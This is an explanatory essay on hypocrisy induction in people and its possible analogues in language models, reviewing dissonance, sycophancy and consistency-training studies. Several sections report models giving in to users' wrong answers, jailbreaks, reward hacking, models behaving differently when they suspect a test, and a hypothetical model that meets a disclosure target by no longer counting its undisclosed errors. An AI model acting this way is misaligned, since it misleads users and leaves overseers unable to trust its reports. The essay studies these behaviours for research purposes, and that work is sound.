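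Hallsworth also describes a failure in which nobody seems to have been shamed. Shoppers in Paris signed a poster about not using plastic bags. Those who then recalled times they had used them took more bags at the checkout than those who only signed. Shoppers who had come without their own bag may have had no practical way to comply. Recalling past trips may also have reminded shoppers how convenient plastic bags were.

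### When the group shares the lapse

McKimmie, Terry and colleagues (2003), in *I'm a hypocrite, but so is everyone else*, tested whether "everybody does it" works as an excuse. They made people feel hypocritical, then varied whether other members of their group behaved the same way and how much participants had that group in mind. Participants who were thinking of themselves as group members but had no support from the group had the greatest need to reduce dissonance. They changed their attitudes the most and also identified less with the group.

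People therefore feel more comfortable with a lapse when others share it, which is a problem for campaigns against common behavior. If most drivers on a road are speeding, each can point to the others as an excuse. But the people who lapsed alone did not do what a campaigner would want either, at least on these measures. They adjusted their opinions and their loyalty to the group. The experiment shows who feels the most pressure, but not whether that pressure would have improved their behavior if they had been given the chance.

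People can also feel discomfort when a member of their own group turns out to be a hypocrite. *Vicarious hypocrisy* (Focella, Stone and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments on this, using sunscreen. In the first, 161 people learned about a hypocrite who was a similar member of their own group, a dissimilar member, or an outsider. Those who learned about the similar member had more favorable attitudes toward sunscreen afterward.

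This is surprising, because observers could simply have concluded that the advice was worthless. Focella and colleagues argue that people who identify strongly with a group feel some of the hypocrite's inconsistency as their own, and that they relieve it by backing the message. The other three experiments tested parts of this account:

- Affirming the group's identity weakened the effect on attitudes (68 participants).
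- More of the strongly identified participants took sunscreen when the hypocrite seemed to have acted by choice (64 participants).
- Giving people something else to blame for their discomfort weakened the effect on taking sunscreen (68 participants).

The results are consistent, and two of the experiments measured whether people took sunscreen, which is better evidence than an attitude rating. But even if the researchers had divided 68 people into just two groups, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about d = 0.7 or larger. The findings also concern a hypocrite from the participants' own group. When the hypocrite was an outsider, attitudes were less favorable.

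### Who finds it easiest to let themselves off

Peterson, Haynes and Olson (2008) studied intentions about health behavior and found that hypocrisy induction worked better on people with high self-esteem, as Aronson's account predicts. Lee's exercise trial suggested the opposite, so self-esteem is not yet a useful guide to whom a campaign should target.

People also differ in how much inconsistency bothers them. *Being hypocritical disturbs some people more than others* reports an experiment in which 108 undergraduates filled in a questionnaire on their preference for consistency, either a month before the procedure or immediately before it. The scores predicted behavior change only among students who had just filled in the questionnaire. A preference for consistency may therefore have little effect unless something brings it to mind. Alternatively, students who have just said they value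 consistency may have set themselves a second standard, in addition to the one they are about to advocate.

People confronted with their hypocrisy can respond by holding more strongly to the standard they broke. In the third of Yousaf and Gobet's experiments, which used 206 people in total, participants ended up with stronger religious attitudes, the opposite of what happened to Fried's identified recyclers. Stronger belief isn't necessarily a good outcome, because someone who remembers skipping prayers can become more convinced that prayer matters and still not pray. Yousaf and Gobet measured feelings and attitudes, and either response would relieve the discomfort without any change in practice.

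They also found that a religious self-affirmation task eliminated the guilt and shame, and that both religious and nonreligious self-affirmation tasks eliminated the change in attitudes. The nonreligious result is more informative because it shows that feeling good about something unrelated can be enough to eliminate that change.

In other research, self-affirmation makes people more open to unwelcome information. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, had women read an article linking caffeine to breast cancer. Women to whom the risk was highly relevant rejected the information more than others did, but participants who had first completed a self-affirmation were less defensive. The two findings are compatible because the two situations differ. A person reading a health warning has to accept a threatening claim, and a secure view of herself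 makes this easier. A person who has gone through hypocrisy induction already accepts the claim, having just urged it on others, and the procedure relies on her discomfort to change her behavior. If that is right, reminding people of their good qualities would make a persuasive leaflet more effective and hypocrisy induction less effective.

### What this means in practice

A water office could easily apply most of these findings. It would choose people who already care about saving water, keep their lapses confidential, and ask them to describe one or two recent lapses without explaining them. It would not mention that most residents have similar lapses. It would give participants a direct, easy way to save water, such as a shower timer, before offering anything else.

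Even a short delay may weaken the effect. Hallsworth describes a study in Vietnam in which children watched a video about eating too much sugar, recorded a summary for children at other schools, and then chose a milk drink. They were less likely to choose sweetened milk than children who had seen a video about transport. Children who spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire before choosing were more likely to pick the sweetened milk. The children did not recall any lapses, so the study tested only the advocacy step. Stone told Hallsworth that induced hypocrisy might be valuable as a "teachable moment," when people are open to tackling a problem seriously. If so, the procedure should lead straight into something that lasts longer, such as a plan or a change to the bathroom.

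The advice about norms is the hardest to follow honestly. Telling people that most others comply should take away the excuse that everyone lapses, but it is true only when most others do comply. The Melbourne researchers got around this by giving households an artificially low average, and the French students in the discrimination experiment read about a survey that had not taken place.

### Deception and discomfort

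Much of the research on hypocrisy induction has involved misleading people. The camera in the Michigan State study was a prop, and an ethics committee today might not approve secretly timing women in a communal shower. Researchers defend such methods by arguing that people behave differently when they know the purpose of an experiment, and they usually explain the deception afterwards. In the 2022 study, researchers fully debriefed the participants.

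A participant who learns in the debriefing that the experimenter deliberately made her uncomfortable can blame the experimenter for the feeling, much like the people in Fried and Aronson's experiment who could blame the room. An honest debriefing, which public campaigns don't give, might therefore undo some of the benefit, though nobody appears to have tested this.

On the usual account, discomfort is what makes people change, so it is harder to justify as an unfortunate side effect. The discomfort is trivial when the lapse is a long shower, but guilt and shame about one's religion are more serious. Some lapses are also not really the person's own, as with the women in Trott's study who cited only their partner's preferences. Asking such a woman to recall the occasion as her own hypocrisy could blame her for something she did not freely choose. Researchers who study sexual behavior could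 reduce this risk by first asking participants whether the decision was theirs, and by letting them skip the question.

Hypocrisy induction holds people to a standard they already accept, so it interferes with their judgment less than induced compliance does. It also doesn't need to involve deception, since a water office can put up the flyers that people sign and a school can show the videos. But publishing these materials makes a leak more harmful, because a person whose name is on the poster has more to lose if her answers about her own showers get out.

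It is unclear whether the procedure works on people who know its purpose. They might resent it and look for excuses, or use it willingly, as some people use a weekly screen-time report. The condom and shower experiments couldn't test this, because they depended on participants not knowing the purpose.

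## Do language models change when shown their own inconsistency?

Language models often change their answers in response to earlier text in a conversation, but there is no good evidence that confronting a model with its own lapse makes it follow its standard better afterwards. Searches for experiments on dissonance and induced compliance in language models turn up several, but none that has a model advocate a standard, shows it its own violation, and then tests it on a new case. Such an experiment may exist under another name. The nearest studies each contain part of the procedure.

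### What a test would need

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text in its context window. The context window is all the text the model can draw on at one time, including its own earlier replies in the conversation. A model in a new conversation usually has no record of previous ones, so it cannot recall a past lapse as a person can. An experimenter has to put the lapse into the context window.

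An experimenter could test hypocrisy induction on sycophancy, the habit of giving in to users. The standard would be that a model should not abandon a correct answer just because the user disagrees. For the advocacy step, the experimenter could ask the model to write advice urging other AI systems to stand by correct answers. For the reminder step, the model could be shown a transcript in which it gave a correct answer, then gave in when the user objected without an argument. The model would then answer a new question on another subject, and the user would object again. The experimenter would measure how often the model keeps its correct answer, rather than how firmly it promises to.

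The transcript should come from a real lapse by the same model. A model that never gives in on a topic has no lapse to be shown, like the students in the Michigan State condom experiment who had none to recall.

Testing language models avoids some difficulties of the human experiments. The experimenter can start any number of conversations from the same point, measure how often the model gives in beforehand without influencing what comes later, and lose no participants before the follow-up. Running 390 conversations per group, enough to detect an effect of d = 0.2, would cost little. But 390 runs of one prompt measure only how one model responds to one wording, and more runs wouldn't show whether the result holds for other wordings. A convincing experiment would need many standards, many transcripts and several models.

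### Essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tried induced compliance on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays favorable to Vladimir Putin, 50 critical of him, and 50 control essays about the normal distribution, each in a separate run. The researchers told it that it could choose which kind to write but that one kind would be more useful. It then answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its ratings still followed the essay, with a gap of 3.8 standard deviations between the favorable and critical groups.

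This could happen without anything like dissonance. A model predicts what comes next from what came before, so praise for Putin makes more praise likely. Lehr and colleagues therefore predicted that offering the model a choice of essay would make no difference. They tested this in a second study of 900 essays, in which half the prompts offered an apparent choice and half demanded one kind of essay.

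The ratings below are in standard deviations from the study's average. A higher number means a more favorable view of Putin.

| Essay | Demanded outright | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Critical | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Offering a choice increased the shift in ratings by a little under 0.3 in each direction, but about three quarters of the shift occurred without it. After a favorable essay, ratings were 0.95 above the control group's when the prompt demanded the essay and 1.24 above when it offered a choice. After a critical essay, they were 0.81 and 1.09 below, respectively. Lehr and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays' quality and how positive they were about Putin, and differences in these ratings did not account for the effect of choice.

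Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o shows a "functional analog of humanlike selfhood," but left open how closely the process resembles attitude change in people. Their preprint called the pattern cognitive consistency. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* calls it cognitive dissonance, a term that implies discomfort to most psychologists.

The effect size is not comparable with results from people, because repeated runs of one model can vary much less than students with different opinions, and that makes d larger. GPT-4o's ratings also moved about as far after a critical essay as after a favorable one. Dissonance theory predicts change only when an essay conflicts with the writer's view, so it can explain both shifts only if GPT-4o's initial view was between those of the two essays.

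Lehr and colleagues treated the effect of choice as the characteristic human pattern, but the many-laboratory replication of induced compliance found that choice made almost no difference to people's attitudes. GPT-4o thus behaved more like the participants described in psychology textbooks than like the students in the largest experiment. This would be expected if it had learned the pattern from written accounts of dissonance, though the result alone doesn't establish that.

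### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) challenged the dissonance interpretation. The three psychologists argued that if the model persuades itself by writing, its ratings should depend on whether it wrote the essay. They repeated the first Putin study three times, and in some runs supplied the finished essay in the user's message. The ratings followed the essay's slant whether or not the model had written it. This held in the chat interface, through the developers' programming interface, and when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message with each speaker labeled.

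This is good evidence that GPT-4o's ratings can shift even when it has no act of its own to justify. But Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, so they did not retest the effect of choice. They argued that slight changes in a prompt's wording often alter a model's output in surprising ways, and that "freely choose" could be one such change. That is plausible, but showing it would take an experiment that replaced those words with equally minor ones unrelated to choice.

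In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues rejected the criticism that they had treated GPT-4o as a person. They said they had written that it mimics dissonance and that their results do not indicate sentience. They also offered new data that they believe invalidate the critics' evidence.

The authorship result matters for the reminder step. If a model's answers drift toward whatever text is in its context window, the model may copy its own lapse from a transcript in which it gives in to a user. A reminder that makes a person uneasy could then make a model repeat the lapse. Comparing the reminder-only group with the group that gets neither step would show whether this happens, and the reminder-only group could do worse.

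### When someone contradicts the model

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested how models respond to a challenge to something they have just said. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point agreement scale. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own rating, and the researchers showed the statement back to it as coming from one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. They also varied the evidence behind the statement over four levels, from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial.

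Qi and Lerman measured how easily a model gave way by dividing the change in its rating by the strength of the challenge:

trust elasticity = movement toward the challenge / (authority × evidence)

Suppose a model's rating moves by two points. If the challenge came from the World Health Organization with a large trial, the elasticity is 2 / (4 × 4), or 0.125. If it came from the Reddit user with a pilot study, the elasticity is 2 / (1 × 1), or 2. A high elasticity therefore means that the rating moved a lot relative to the strength of the challenge.

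The averages below come from taking each model's score on the clearly false claims and adding the differences Qi and Lerman report. The overstated claims exaggerate a real biological mechanism, and the absolutist ones state a reasonable claim as if it had no exceptions.

| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Absolutist claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
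| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.218 | 0.245 |
| Grok-3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.727 |

Qi and Lerman describe the scores on clearly false claims as near zero, which is fair for Qwen. But Llama moved more on clearly false claims than Qwen or GPT-4o did on either of the other kinds of claim. Comparisons between models are rough because each model faced objections it generated itself, and some may have been more persuasive than others.

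They also tested whether internal measures from two of the models predicted which ratings moved. In Qwen, ratings moved slightly more when the model's stated confidence didn't match the probabilities it gave to the seven possible ratings. In Llama, they moved slightly more when the challenge changed how evenly the model spread those probabilities. The correlations were 0.18 and 0.19, so each measure accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation, and neither predicted changes in both models.

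Qi and Lerman call this process cognitive dissonance resolution, but it differs from hypocrisy induction. The conflict comes from an outside source, and a model that revises a health claim after hearing of a large trial may be right to do so. Hypocrisy induction is meant to bring behavior closer to a standard that stays the same, whereas Qi and Lerman measure how readily a model gives up an opinion it has stated.

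### Accusing a model of a lapse

Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, came closer to the reminder step. They had one model write 20 scenarios containing a contradiction and another expand them into 200 variations, which they gave to DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Another model scored the replies. In the sample they print, they tell Llama that it considers itself environmentally conscious but often uses single-use plastics, and ask how it reconciles the two.

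Llama's reply admitted the contradiction, blamed it on convenience, a lack of alternatives and social norms, and described carrying a reusable bottle and shopping at farmers' markets. A participant in a human experiment might write something much like this, but a language model has never bought a bottle of water. The reply shows that a model can produce a confession, excuses and good intentions without having lapsed. A model's confession is therefore poor evidence that it has recognized a real fault or will act differently.

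Kundu and Goswami reported few contradictions, with average scores between 0.7 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. Overall dissonance was low in 86 percent of DeepSeek's replies, 79.5 percent of Mixtral's and 59.5 percent of Llama's. They also concluded that the models rationalized extensively, based on average rationalization scores of 2.2 to 2.4 out of 3.

That second conclusion may be backwards. In the main text, a higher score means a more elaborate justification, but the scoring model's instructions, printed in the appendix, give 0 for extreme rationalization and 3 for directly admitting the inconsistency. If the scoring model followed those instructions, the high scores mean that the replies mostly admitted the fault. The internal consistency scale has the same problem. Scores near zero would mean incoherent replies according to the main text but coherent ones according to the instructions,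 and coherent replies are far more likely. Either way, Kundu and Goswami scored only what the models wrote about the contradiction and did not test them on a new case to see whether anything changed.

Long conversations offer a more realistic kind of lapse. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) examines how models respond to users with delusional beliefs after a long exchange. The safer models often took responsibility for earlier missteps while redirecting the user. The admission may not have caused the better behavior, since a model that is better at noticing delusions would probably both admit its missteps and redirect the user. An experimenter could test this by inserting the admission into some conversations and leaving it out of others.

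### Two other meanings of hypocrisy

Researchers also use "hypocrisy" to mean a double standard, in which someone condemns others for what he does himself. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), two psychologists tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on problems that require combining background rates with new evidence. In one, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates which one is the doctor, then learns that the man (or the woman) recently performed surgery, and estimates again.

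The models did about as well as people. But they condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned in the same way, and did so more strongly than human participants had in an earlier study. The experiments covered 48 conditions and more than 5,000 trials.

Vitali and Banaji did not confront the models with the inconsistency, so their findings do not show how a model would respond. Their materials could be used to test this, but the test would need to distinguish two ways of removing the double standard. A model shown that it had condemned someone for reasoning it also uses could become more lenient, which would be an improvement, or it could start giving worse estimates to avoid looking sexist, which would not.

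One detail of their first study bears directly on whether earlier answers constrain later ones. They asked each model how often male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery, and the models almost always put the figure for nurses at exactly 0 percent. If p is the chance that the man is the doctor before the new evidence, and a and b are the shares of male doctors and male nurses who perform surgery, the chance after learning that he performed surgery is:

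p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

This equals 1 when b is 0, whatever p is. Claude gave 100 percent in all 210 runs in which it had stated the figure for nurses first, but its median estimate was 95 percent when it made the estimate first. Order had a similar but smaller effect on GPT-4o, and a still smaller one on people. So a model's answers can be more consistent once it has stated the premise. This doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for consistency, since having the zero in its context window also makes the calculation easier to get right.

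The second use of the word concerns a mismatch between a model's internal state and its output. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, measured this in three small models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and looked for a combination of features that separates true claims from false ones under neutral questioning. They then had a user confidently assert a wrong answer and asked the model to explain whether the user was right. The hypocrisy gap is:

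H = T − F

T is the truth score when the model considers the correct claim under neutral questioning, and F is the score while it writes its explanation under pressure. Both scores are standardized. A large H suggests that the model has internal signals of the truth that do not carry over into its explanation.

Shiromani and colleagues tested whether H could pick out replies that sided with the wrong user even though the model's internal signals pointed to the right answer. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen reply of this kind scores higher than a randomly chosen reply that isn't, where guessing gives 0.5.

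| Model | AUROC | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.61 |

The method works moderately well on Gemma, but the other two intervals include 0.5, the score expected from guessing. H beat a simpler measure based on the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, but that measure scored only 0.41 to 0.49, no better than guessing. Shiromani and colleagues caution that "internal belief" is shorthand for a direction in the model's activity.

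Nobody showed these models their own inconsistency either. If the measure became reliable, it could help with the reminder step by distinguishing a model that gave in despite having the right answer from one that didn't know it. Only the first has broken a standard of standing by correct answers.

### Telling the causes apart

If a model did behave better after both steps, there would be at least three possible causes. It could be imitating human text, which contains many stories of people who notice their hypocrisy and reform. It could be complying with the user, since someone who points out a model's mistake presumably wants the model to stop making it. Or it could have a tendency toward self-consistency, meaning that its own earlier words and actions affect its later output more than the same words and actions from someone else would.

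Experiments on other psychological effects suggest that imitation is a concern. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a test of conformity modeled on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. The models ignored the group and answered correctly when the prompt did not name the experiment. When it did, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed, but two Llama models did not. For another classic effect, Llama 70B showed the expected pattern in 46.2 percent of cases with the familiar materials but only 3.8 percent with a new subject, apparently because it had learned the particular experiment. gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent, so familiarity does not fully explain the effect in every model.

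The evidence for self-consistency is weaker. The authorship result counts against it for GPT-4o. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes models that received self-contradictory identities in their instructions and still preferred them when offered coherent ones. This preference was less pronounced in the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so results from GPT-4o may not carry over to later models.

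Three changes to the two-step experiment would each weaken one of the causes:

| Change to the experiment | If the cause is imitation | If the cause is compliance | If the cause is self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an arbitrary standard that has no familiar story about hypocrisy attached | The improvement shrinks | It stays | It stays |
| Have the user praise the lapse before the new case | It may stay | It shrinks or reverses | It stays |
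| Attribute the lapse to another model | It may shrink | It stays | It disappears |

The last change is the most useful for hypocrisy induction, which depends on the lapse being one's own. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar control with eight models. It inserts an answer into the conversation, attributes it to either the model or someone else, and later corrects it. A hypocrisy study could do the same with a transcript containing a standard and a lapse, keeping the wording identical and changing only the speaker's name.

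An arbitrary standard could be to end every list with its shortest item. The model would write in favor of the rule, be shown a list in which it broke the rule, and then write a new list on another topic. The model's argument for the rule would still be in its context window and could work as an instruction, so this experiment would need an advocacy-only group at least as much as the one with swimmers did.

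## What does the human evidence imply for consistency training of AI models?

Research on hypocrisy induction can help AI developers decide what to check when they train a model to be consistent, but it gives little reason to expect that the training will work. In some experiments, consistency training made models much harder to mislead, but in others it strengthened the fault it might have removed. It works by changing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it does not rely on anything like discomfort. But with both methods, a gap between two things that should agree can close in the wrong direction.

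### How consistency training works

A model that answers a question correctly may change its answer when the user adds "I think it's A." Developers can train against this by collecting good answers and teaching the model to imitate them. Consistency training takes the good answer from the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a version with four steps:

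1. Write a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped prompt that adds something irrelevant, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt before training starts, and save its reply as the target.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give the saved reply to the wrapped prompt.
4. Test the model on prompts that were not in the training data.

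The third step trains the model to reduce a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. Suppose the target is "B" and the user's hint has lowered the probability of "B" to 0.3. The loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. The saved reply stays the same, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the model responds to the wrapped prompt.

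*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced this method. Training against one kind of bias also reduced biased reasoning of eight other kinds. The researchers did not need to know the correct answers, but they did need a prompt without the bias, which is not always possible to write. For example, some models favor an option because of its position in the list, and the options in a multiple-choice question always appear in some order.

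Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activity instead of its words. Their activation consistency training penalizes the squared difference between the activity the wrapped prompt produces and the activity the clean prompt produced in the original model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two more internal targets and applies the approach to new problems, including attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply.

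### What it achieved

Irpan and colleagues measured how often five Google models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Training on saved replies raised the rate by 10 to 13 percentage points in four small and medium-sized models. In the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only from 86.0 to 89.2 percent because that model already resisted most suggestions. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

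They also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that hide a harmful request in something else, such as a role-play, to get a model to answer it. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmless requests looked harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Percentage of requests | Before training | Matching internal activity | Matching saved replies |
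|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, first test set | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, second test set | 47.2 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, first test set | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 |
| Harmless requests answered, second test set | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

Training the model to match saved replies stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in the first set, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last row. Some other training settings improved safety less but caused fewer of these refusals. The harmless sets had only about 100 requests each, and these were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer needless refusals.

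The method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that if the model doesn't, the method can train it to be consistently unsafe, so they filtered their jailbreak data.

### Self-critique against written principles

An older method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), uses a written standard. Researchers at Anthropic had a model answer a prompt, criticize its answer against one of the standard's principles, and revise it. They then trained the model on the revisions so that it would give the better answer straight away. In a later stage, the model compared pairs of answers, and its preferences replaced human ratings of harmlessness.

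This is closer to hypocrisy induction in form, because the model has to spell out how its own answer falls short. One comparison resembles leaving out the reminder step. Revised answers were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it revised directly. But the critique and the revision concerned the same answer, so the comparison does not show that seeing one lapse improves the next answer. The standard used to judge the answers also came from the developers, not the model.

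### Training models to act on their stated values

Models, like people, do not always act on the values they state. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found that models claimed to be 77.5 percent altruistic on average but behaved altruistically 65.6 percent of the time. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) scored how well models' actions matched their stated values, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.653.

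It is hard to find an experiment that trains a model's behavior toward its own stated values while holding those values fixed. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose something similar. They point out that models often claim to behave better than they do, and suggest using those claims as a training signal so that models live up to them more reliably. They argue for a research program but report no experiment. Two other papers from 2026 each test a part of the idea.

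For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each, GPT-4o rated whether the advice should encourage or discourage each of ten basic values, such as security and tradition. GPT-4o then wrote the advice, and other models judged which values it supported. Agreement between the ratings and the advice was 0.451, where 1 would be perfect and random answers scored about 0.30. Asking GPT-4o to reason in steps first lowered agreement to 0.422. On a sample of 500 situations, reasoning first also lowered agreement in two of the three other models tested.

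The researchers then added a system that compares a draft with the model's stated values, lists the mismatches, and rewrites the draft. After two rounds, agreement rose to 0.577. The system used the same scoring procedure that later graded the results, which would favor it, but in blind comparisons, people who had a preference also chose the rewritten version about 65 percent of the time. None of this changed the model's weights, so the next draft would have the same faults. A developer could train the model on the rewritten advice, which would be a form of consistency training with the stated values as the standard.

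*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a different kind of agreement, between the examples a model writes and its later judgments of them. Models received 158 principles and wrote examples that complied with each one and examples that violated it. Each model then judged its own examples in a new context. GPT-5.1's judgments matched the intended label 99.8 percent of the time in Chinese, while one Qwen model's matched only 71 percent of the time.

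The mismatches were rarely double standards. Of 200 that the researchers checked, 164 occurred because the model had not written the kind of example it was supposed to, and only 30 because it had misjudged a correct example. The researchers then trained three small models with a penalty for differences between their internal activity when writing and when judging. Compared with similar training without the penalty, accuracy on examples that violated a principle rose by 19.4 points in one model, 3.4 in another and 0.3 in the third. These gains are in recognizing violations, and they do not show whether a model would avoid committing them.

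### How the parts match

Consistency training and hypocrisy induction both need a standard, a departure from it, and something that pushes behavior back:

| Part | Hypocrisy induction | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | What the person urges others to do | The saved reply to the clean prompt |
| Discrepancy | The lapses the person recalls | The different reply to the wrapped prompt |
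| Pressure to change | Discomfort, on the usual account | Weight changes that reduce the loss |
| Who decides how the gap closes | The person | The developer, by choosing the loss |

Irpan and colleagues screened the data for their jailbreak experiment much as McCartan screened for drivers who disapproved of speeding but did it anyway. They kept only harmful requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, so every training example contained both a standard and a lapse.

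Consistency training differs from hypocrisy induction in how it produces change. A person confronted with a lapse can make an excuse instead of changing, but training changes a model's weights whether or not the model has any representation of having lapsed. The model doesn't need to see its two replies side by side, or to remember its lapses, since the developer's training data contains them. The change also stays in the weights after training ends, while a swimmer's discomfort may be gone after one short shower.

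Consistency training also uses a different standard from hypocrisy induction. It compares the model's behavior with its reply to a clean prompt, which is another piece of behavior that the model has not recommended to anyone. Using the model's stated values as the standard would be a closer match, but it would raise the question of whether to change the words or the actions, which training on clean prompts mostly avoids.

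### A toy example

This example is an illustration with invented numbers. A model says that it would disclose an error in its own work 95 percent of the time, but it does so 60 percent of the time. Let s be the stated rate and b the rate in its behavior. A developer who wants the two to agree might train the model with this loss:

loss = (s − b)²

If a model says it discloses 95 percent of its errors but actually discloses 60 percent, the loss starts at (0.95 − 0.60)² = 0.1225. It falls to zero if the model comes to disclose 95 percent of its errors, or if it goes on disclosing 60 percent and learns to say 60 percent. Any other rate also gives zero loss, as long as the stated and actual rates match.

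The formula pushes the stated rate, s, down exactly as hard as it pushes the actual disclosure rate, b, up, so the result depends on which is easier to change. Suppose the stated rate moves four times as fast, which is plausible because changing it only requires a different answer to one question. The stated rate would then fall from 95 to 67 percent while the actual rate rose from 60 to 67 percent. The gap would be gone, but the model would disclose only 7 more errors in every 100.

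A developer can rule this out by fixing the standard at 0.95:

loss = (0.95 − b)² + (0.95 − s)²

Only 95/95 brings this loss to zero. The second term is necessary because the same weights produce both the statement and the behavior, so training one could shift the other. Public advocacy is meant to keep people from lowering their standard, but it is a weaker restraint than a term in a loss. Some participants in Fried's recycling study lowered the standard even after advocating it.

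The 60/60 solution has some value. A model that correctly reports disclosing 60 percent of its errors is more useful to someone deciding whether to check its work than one that wrongly reports 95 percent. Pres and colleagues distinguish training a model's description of itself to fit its behavior from training its behavior to fit the description, and they see uses for both. Developers should choose between these aims before training, because a loss that measures only the gap between description and behavior doesn't determine which of them changes.

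Holding the stated standard constant while training behavior to match it also helps only if the standard is good. If the model's stated disclosure rate had been 30 percent of its errors and its actual rate 60 percent, this training would cut disclosure in half.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in four ways, producing 108 test models, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One group had learned to agree with users' wrong arithmetic, such as the claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Matching saved replies increased this sycophancy by 10 percentage points on average, and matching internal activity increased it by 18.8. The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task, by 48.5 and 55.2 points.

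Africa and Mani's sycophantic models already agreed with users on clean prompts, so the training targets were sycophantic too. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose clean replies were mostly sound. Hypocrisy induction likewise needs people to advocate a standard worth meeting. Africa and Mani also suggest that consistency training strengthens behavior that stays the same across prompts and weakens behavior that varies. The sycophantic replies all followed a similar template of praise and agreement, while the reward hacking took many forms.

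### Three things to check

Developers should measure what a model does, because its statements can improve without its behavior improving. In people, a change in intention tends to produce a change in behavior only about half as large. Similarly, in the experiment on advice, when Rakshit and colleagues corrected only the reasoning that came before the advice, agreement with the model's stated values rose from 0.432 to 0.444 at best, far less than when they corrected the advice itself. To test disclosure, a developer could plant errors in the model's work and count how many it reports.

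The test should also look like ordinary work. The swimmers in Santa Cruz did not know anyone was timing their showers, and a model may behave better when something in the prompt suggests a test. Pres and colleagues worry that strong pressure to be consistent could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognize when developers are evaluating it. They do not consider this a decisive objection, but it is a reason to vary how tests look.

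The effects of consistency training need to be tested in new situations and at later dates. Most hypocrisy experiments measured one act soon after the procedure, and the follow-ups were disappointing. Models do better on new situations in at least one respect, since training against one bias reduced eight others. But the side effects can be just as broad. Africa and Mani found that after consistency training that was not about harmful requests, their models' average score for complying with such requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

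A trained model does not forget over time as a person might, so its behavior would change later mainly because developers keep training it. Training on another task could undo the effect of consistency training, and so could moving to a larger model. Africa and Mani found signs that the effects reverse in larger models, with reward hacking increasing at 70 billion parameters, though they ran too few models of that size to be sure. They recommend testing for bad behavior both before and after consistency training. The follow-up studies in people are a reason to repeat the same test after every later round of training.

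Finally, developers should look for the model's equivalents of an excuse. Suppose the toy model made 100 errors and disclosed 60, and the developer relies on the model to say what counts as an error. If the model stops counting 37 of the 40 errors it failed to disclose, its disclosure rate rises to 60 out of 63, or 95 percent, even though it has disclosed no more errors. People who trivialize a lapse do much the same. Someone other than the model should therefore decide what counts as an error, and the developer should check that the list of errors stays the same length.

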